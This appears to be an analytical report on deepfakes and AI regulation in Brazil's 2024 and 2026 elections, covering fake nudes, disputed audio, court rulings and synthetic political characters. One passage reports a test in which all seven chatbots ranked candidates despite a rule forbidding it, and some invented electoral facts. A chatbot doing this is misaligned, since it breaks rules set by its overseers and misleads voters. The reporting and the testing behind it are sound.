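The 2018 article opened with a fake video of Michelle Obama undressing, and sexual fakes were among the worst abuses of 2024. The five women DFRLab identified as victims included Tabata Amaral and Marina Helena, both candidates for mayor of São Paulo. Data Privacy Brasil also found fake nudes of female candidates in several municipalities. In a University of Brasília dissertation, Ingrid Borges de Azevedo analysed 101 regional court rulings on deepfakes from these elections and concluded that such attacks on women are a form of gender-based political violence. The deepfake ban covers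 audio and video but not still images, so a woman targeted with a fake photo has to rely on the general ban on fabricated content or on other laws.

Satire made up only a tenth of DFRLab's cases, but a study by the communication school of Fundação Getulio Vargas found that most of the AI content that gained traction was satirical and easy to recognise, according to The Brazilian Report. The two results are compatible because DFRLab counted complaints and discussions, and candidates complain about fakes that hurt them, while the Vargas study looked at what spread.

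### Closed apps and disputed recordings

WhatsApp was the main platform in 25 of DFRLab's cases, against 13 for Instagram, three for TikTok, two for X and one for YouTube. The researchers gave no platform for the other 34. The figure for X is low partly because Brazil had blocked it for much of the campaign. WhatsApp's lead fits the 2018 article's prediction that false content would be hardest to restrain on messaging apps. But the researchers could read only public groups, and most WhatsApp conversations are private. They could learn of a fake in a family chat only if somebody complained about it elsewhere.

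A count based on complaints also cannot show what share of campaign material was synthetic, because that requires examining the material itself. Santano (2025), in *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*, examined TikTok videos from 4 September to 28 October 2024 to check how often campaigns used AI. This approach does not depend on what people notice and report, but it works only on a platform that outsiders can search. TikTok accounted for three of DFRLab's 78 cases.

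Audio is the hardest format to check because it has no visual cues, such as lip movements or lighting. Data Privacy Brasil found that people had particular trouble recognising AI in audio messages on messaging apps. The TSE signed agreements with platforms in August 2024, but NetLab UFRJ pointed out that monitoring depends on identifying synthetic media and archiving it for later analysis. Once a voice message has passed through dozens of private chats, there may be no original to examine.

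During the Fortaleza runoff, a recording circulated on WhatsApp in which a voice that sounded like the candidate André Fernandes discussed giving money to pastors and community leaders to buy votes. Fernandes called it a deepfake and blamed his opponent, Leitão, but had produced no evidence by late November. The fact-checking project Comprova consulted experts and ran the clip through detection tools, with inconclusive results. Voters had to choose between the two candidates without knowing whether the recording was genuine. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that real wrongdoers get from this kind of uncertainty. Lemos and his co-authors had warned in 2018 that forensic science was lagging behind fake video, and in 2024 the same was true of fake audio.

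### Courts that disagreed

Judges also struggled with the definition of a deepfake. In Gravataí, in southern Brazil, a candidate for councillor posted an image of a mayoral candidate and his running mate as clowns, with a complaint about the local health service. The pair asked the court to cancel the councillor candidate's registration. One judge accepted that the image was a deepfake and ordered its removal, but another then said it was not a deepfake but a "crude montage". Article 9-C supports the second judge, because it covers only audio and video, and this was a still image. The general ban would not have applied either, because nobody would take the clown costumes for a statement of fact.

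Disagreements went beyond such basic errors. IDP's *Construindo Consensos* compared the decisions of the regional electoral courts and recorded where they agreed and differed. The issues included how to treat deepfakes in private groups and how much potential for harm a fake must have to fall under the ban. If a post in a private WhatsApp group does not count as campaign advertising, the ban does not cover the place where many fakes circulate. If judges demand proof of potential harm, the ban is no longer as simple and quick to apply.

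### Deterrence or a false alarm

Jackson and Woolley (2026) recall in *Os reais perigos da IA para a democracia* that 2024 began with predictions that AI-driven disinformation would soon become the greatest threat to global stability. The Brazilian Report concluded that AI was less disruptive in Brazil than people had feared.

The TSE can claim some credit, since it published its rules seven months before the vote, also applied them to the pre-campaign period, and threatened offenders with the loss of office. Campaigns mostly used AI to save money. Victims could also complain to the authorities, who had received reports of 49 of DFRLab's 78 cases.

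But several candidates posted apparently forbidden deepfakes on their own accounts under their own names, which suggests that they did not fear disqualification. Perhaps they did not know the rule or did not think it covered harmless videos. More importantly, the new penalties were aimed at campaigns. Someone with no link to a campaign had no candidacy to lose and, as DFRLab noted, the resolution did not say how the court would detect or punish false content from ordinary supporters. Yet Data Privacy Brasil found that deepfakes made by the public had relatively little impact in the first round. If fear of the TSE had been the main thing holding deepfakes back, we would expect people outside the campaigns to have made more use of them.

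That suggests the threat was overestimated, at least with the tools of 2024. Marçal's forgery points to one reason. A false document was enough to put a drug accusation before voters two days before the election, so a more sophisticated fake would have added little. The evidence is weaker for private chats and for small towns with few journalists, where a convincing fake voice message could have misled voters without any monitor finding out. A low overall impact also doesn't lessen the harm to the women whose faces appeared in fake nudes.

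## Deepfakes and AI rules in the 2026 general election

Two years after the municipal elections, more than 158 million Brazilians were eligible to vote for president, state governors and members of Congress. The first round was set for 4 October 2026 and any runoff for 25 October, according to Brasil de Fato's *O atraso digital da esquerda e as eleições de 2026* (2026). By then, one person with no technical training could make a realistic political video for about $4.

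There is no known column or interview in which Lemos discusses AI in this election, before or after the vote. He writes every week, so he may well have commented, but his opinion of the 2026 rules and the cases below is unknown.

In mid-2026, Lemos's institute, ITS Rio, and Redes Cordiais published *Guia IA + Eleições*, a guide for journalists that does not list him as an author. The guide shares the view that the deepfake predictions for 2024 did not come true, and adds that most disinformation still consists of false text, real images out of context and misleading cuts of genuine video. The change, in the institute's view, is that convincing fakes have become almost free to make, including versions tailored to different audiences. The guide cites Hany Farid, a forensic specialist whom Lemos and his co-authors quoted in 2018. Farid now expects that within a year or two it will be practically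 impossible for people to tell real images from synthetic ones by eye.

The guide advises reporters not to rely on detection software, because people who make fakes learn to get around each new tool. It recommends tracing where a clip came from, mapping how it spread and asking who gains from it. It also suggests using AI to compare the platforms' archives of political ads with the spending candidates declare to the TSE.

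### What the court changed in March 2026

The TSE approved Resolution 23,755 on 2 March 2026. It kept the 2024 labeling requirement and deepfake ban and added a blackout period. From 72 hours before each round until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new synthetic content that alters the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labeled. The blackout covers the last days before a vote, when court orders tend to come too late. It would probably not have stopped Pablo Marçal's forged medical record in 2024.

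The second major change bars companies that supply AI tools from letting their systems rank, recommend or favour candidates, even when a user asks. If a voter asks ChatGPT who has the best health policy, it may describe the candidates' proposals but may not say whose are best or list the names in an order that suggests a preference.

AI tools also may not produce sexual scenes involving candidates, or electoral content that amounts to political violence against women. This ban responds to the fake nudes of 2024, but it works only against companies the court can reach. Michelotti and Dourado (2026), in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*, point out that the resolution does not address small firms with no representative in Brazil, which tend to be the ones behind "nudify" apps. They add that the resolution defines artificial intelligence but not "chatbot" or "generative AI".

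For *Boca de IA* (2026), ITS Rio tested whether chatbots complied with the rule by putting election questions to seven systems: ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Claude. In March, before the rule took effect, six of the seven ranked candidates to some degree. In May, with the rule in force, all seven did, so no company had fully complied. These figures count systems that produced any ranking, so they do not show that the practice became more frequent.

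The researchers also found invented or outdated facts in about 4% of answers in both rounds. Perplexity had the highest rate in March, at 15%, and one of its answers was that Brazil would hold no presidential election in 2026. The errors in May were milder. DeepSeek, for example, placed the presidential candidate Ronaldo Caiado in a party he had left. The second report is now on file in a proceeding at the federal prosecution service, the MPF. Proving a breach will be difficult, because a chatbot can give two users different answers to the same question.

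The justice who steered the new rules through the court defended them in Correio da Manhã (2026), arguing that fighting disinformation must involve more than removing content after it has done harm. Critics were more concerned about what the rules left undefined.

### Dona Maria

Their main example was Dona Maria, an AI-generated elderly Black woman who complains on Instagram about food prices and tariffs and blames President Lula for them. Elderly Black women are among Lula's strongest supporters. *Brazil's 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation* (Dias, 2026) describes how Daniel Cristiano dos Santos, a 37-year-old Uber driver from Rio de Janeiro state, made her with Google's AI tools. One video had more than 8 million views and 20,000 comments, most of them apparently from people who thought she was real.

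Santos denies having an electoral purpose. He reported earning about $200 a month from Instagram, and he sells a $20 course on making such characters and removing the watermarks that identify the videos as synthetic. Because he is not a candidate, he has no registration or office to lose.

In late April 2026, three parties in Lula's coalition asked the TSE to suspend the profile. They alleged early campaigning, false information and the lack of a clear AI notice. Right-wing outlets called the suit censorship, and one published an "exclusive interview" with the character. The case went to Justice Estela Aranha, a specialist in digital law, and was still pending in mid-May.

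Lawyers disagreed about whether Dona Maria was a deepfake. Paulo Rená da Silva Santarém of IRIS, a Brazilian internet research institute, thought the rules did not settle whether all realistic AI content counts or only content meant to mislead. "If there is room for divergence, there will be divergent rulings," he told Dias. IRIS and other groups, including the free-expression organisation Artigo 19 (unrelated to Article 19 of the Marco Civil), warned in a technical brief that unclear criteria could lead to excessive litigation over ordinary people's legitimate speech.

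The electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser considered the illegality "evident", since the ban applies to everyone and not only to campaigns. The wording partly supports him, because it expressly covers fictitious people, such as the synthetic Dona Maria. But it also requires that the deepfake help or harm a candidacy, and the official campaign would not begin until August. It is less clear whether months of abuse directed at a president seeking re-election count as campaigning.

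### The video of Jair Bolsonaro

The TSE faced a similar question about a much more prominent video. On 25 July 2026, the Liberal Party (PL) held the convention that made Senator Flávio Bolsonaro its presidential candidate. The party showed a video there with a synthetic copy of the face and voice of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro. The synthetic Bolsonaro described himself as "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked supporters to receive Flávio "with open arms" as their candidate, according to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026).

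The federation of Lula's Workers' Party and two smaller parties sued. It argued that the video was an illegal use of AI and early campaigning, and asked the court to take it down. Flávio Bolsonaro's lawyers replied that a message shown at a party convention is not campaign advertising.

The case went to Kassio Nunes Marques, the TSE's president, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the STF. Observers expected him to favour free speech more than Alexandre de Moraes had. In 2025 he had voted with the minority that wanted to keep Article 19 intact. *Inteligência Artificial domina a campanha e representa risco para a eleição* (Júnior, 2026), published in the Manaus newspaper A Crítica, reported that Nunes Marques signalled in early August that the court might allow harmless deepfakes, and that the TSE postponed a meeting on the subject the following week.

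The PL was already planning more appearances by the synthetic Bolsonaro if the court approved the first, according to Correio da Manhã's *Cuidado! Um robô pode decidir o seu voto nas eleições deste ano* (2026). The newspaper imagined this could lead to a synthetic Juscelino Kubitschek, president from 1956 to 1961, endorsing Caiado, and a synthetic Getúlio Vargas, who died in 1954, calling on workers to re-elect Lula. By the day of the judgment, however, Correio do Povo's *TSE julga hoje regras para deepfakes e IA em campanhas eleitorais* predicted that the court would keep the ban even for labelled material.

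On 1 September the justices voted 4 to 3 not to fine Flávio Bolsonaro. Nunes Marques reasoned that the convention was an event for party members, that the video contained no explicit request for votes, and that streaming the convention online did not automatically turn it into advertising aimed at the electorate. André Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira agreed with him. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented. They argued that even if the video was lawful inside the convention, it became unlawful once the party broadcast it live on social media.

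The dissenters had the more realistic view of modern conventions, which parties stage largely for people watching elsewhere. The majority's position has the advantage of applying the same test for early campaigning to real and synthetic videos. If Jair Bolsonaro had recorded the same words himself, they would not have contained an explicit request for votes either.

In a separate 5–2 vote, the court defined the deepfakes it would punish during the rest of the campaign. Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) lists three criteria:

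1. The content is synthetic.
2. It is realistic enough to confuse a voter.
3. It creates or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person.

The ban applies only if the content is also electoral advertising. It exempts stylised avatars, drawings and caricatures that nobody would take for real, and technical improvements to picture or sound. Coura (2026), in *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake*, a report for the legal news site JOTA, also stressed that the ban covers only realistic content.

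That requirement narrows the strict reading that the same court applied in the Fortaleza case in May. Villas Bôas Cueva wanted to keep it and punish any synthetic content, however crude, intended to help or harm a candidacy. Under the majority's version, judges must again decide what would confuse a voter, and they may disagree, as they did in 2024.

The PL won its case but can no longer do most of what it had hoped to do next. If it had used the same video in a campaign advertisement in September, the video would have met all three criteria, as would a realistic depiction of Kubitschek or Vargas. Dona Maria also seems to fit the definition, so the remaining dispute is whether her videos are electoral advertising.

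The court decided 38 days after the convention, more than two weeks into the official campaign. Later that month, Kaiser (2026) argued in *Inteligência artificial e democracia*, a column for the magazine Veja, that a formal ban is not enough when content circulates faster than the electoral courts can respond.

### Should a label or consent be enough?

As in 2024, campaign deepfakes are illegal even if they are labeled and the person shown has given permission. The Bolsonaro video is a good test of that policy because it showed a father endorsing his son, and few viewers can have doubted that he supported him. If the father approves the script and the video is labeled as synthetic, it is hard to say who has been deceived. Banning such a video suppresses a political message that would be legal as a letter read aloud on stage.

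Some uses of AI could also help voters. Rafael Maciel, a lawyer whom Júnior interviewed, considers the convention video irregular under the current resolution but would be open to a change in the law. He suggests that voters could put questions about a candidate's programme to a chatbot that looks and speaks like the candidate, if the law allows it and the chatbot is clearly identified as one. He mentions Colombia, where campaigns used AI heavily in that year's presidential election and the debate was about whether content was defamatory, not whether it was synthetic.

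The case against relying on consent is that it protects the person shown rather than the voter. A politician can consent to a video that makes him look healthier or more eloquent than he is. Dead politicians cannot consent, and their heirs may have their own political interests. Consent is also slow to verify during a campaign, particularly if the person is in prison.

Labels inform voters only if they stay attached. Anyone can crop a notice out of a clip or record the part of the video where it does not appear, and Santos was charging $20 to teach people to remove watermarks. If an unlabelled copy reaches a family WhatsApp group, the campaign that labelled the original correctly can deny responsibility for it. Campaigns would then have a lawful way to circulate realistic fakes.

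That practical problem makes a total ban on realistic deepfakes in campaign advertising defensible, even though it also forbids some honest videos. But under the September criteria, a deepfake must be realistic enough to confuse a voter, so a campaign could argue that a video with a large, permanent label doesn't qualify because it confuses nobody. If judges accept that argument, campaigns will be able to use labels as a defence after all.

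### How common synthetic content was

The available counts all show a lot of AI material, but they measure different things. The fact-checking agency Lupa found that fake content made with AI rose by 308% from 2024 to 2025, to about four times the earlier level, as Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reported. Dias notes that scams predominated in 2024, while most of the 2025 material had an ideological slant. Neither year had a general election, so the increase is not simply the effect of a presidential campaign.

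Lupa then worked with FAAP, a university in São Paulo, to study posts that had already gone viral. They found at least 40 AI-generated political videos and images between February and June 2026, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). Detection tools frequently failed to identify them. Forty is a small number for five months, but these fakes are the most likely to have mattered, because the count leaves out the many that hardly anyone saw. The tools' failures are worrying because a platform that has to remove unlabelled AI content without waiting for a complaint must first recognise it.

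Lula was the target of one in four AI items in a survey of the pre-campaign period, and Flávio Bolsonaro was the second most frequent target, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA* (2026). Two days before the first round, the newspaper's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) reported results from VigIA, a Lupa project that examined 920 pieces of content made with AI during the election period. The project found that 554 of them, or 60%, were deepfakes, and that most of the posts lacked the required label.

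The 60% is a share of AI content, not of everything voters saw. If AI content made up 1% of posts, deepfakes would make up about 0.6%. The 554 posts Lupa found were not necessarily illegal, because the court's ban covers only electoral advertising. Nor does the difference between the 554 and DFRLab's 78 cases from 2024 show a sevenfold increase in deepfakes, because VigIA started from AI content itself rather than from complaints and discussions.

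The missing labels are more telling, because campaigns and platforms had had two years to get used to the labelling rule.

In a survey by Projeto Brief, a communication lab, fewer than half of the participants recognised that a video was made with AI, Júnior reported, though 70% believed that AI could be used to influence the election. A result based on one video depends heavily on which video the researchers choose. It also doesn't show how often people dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

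### Scale and votes

A voter can mistake a synthetic video for a real one without changing their mind about a candidate. Many who watched Dona Maria insult Lula may have already disliked him, and view counts don't distinguish them from undecided voters. She resembles a group that favours Lula, which suggests how such a character might persuade, but nobody has shown that the viewers came from that group.

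A researcher interviewed in *IA amplia escala das campanhas, mas não é atalho para vencer eleição* (César, 2026) argued that AI lowers a campaign's costs but does not by itself win votes. Producing more content helps only if it also reaches more people and holds their attention. The imitations of Dona Maria support this. Large pro-Lula pages used the same cheap technique to make their own version, in which she regrets having believed in Bolsonaro, but by mid-May its most successful video had only about 2,000 likes.

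The original character, Dona Maria, is also the best evidence for the opposing view. Low production costs let thousands of people try, and the few who succeed can reach as many people as a well-known politician without a party, a budget or a candidacy. Santos told the BBC that the algorithm delivers topics that provoke outrage, and that a video that is "too truthful" without a "spicy edge" does not spread. By Santos's account, the platforms' ranking systems contributed more to Dona Maria's reach than her realistic face did.

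The Projeto Brief survey and the counts by Lupa and its partners all date from before the first round, and none measured how anyone voted. To estimate a fake's effect on the vote, researchers would need to know which voters saw it and compare their choices with those of similar voters who did not. Private WhatsApp groups make it very difficult to find out who saw a fake, as they did in 2018.
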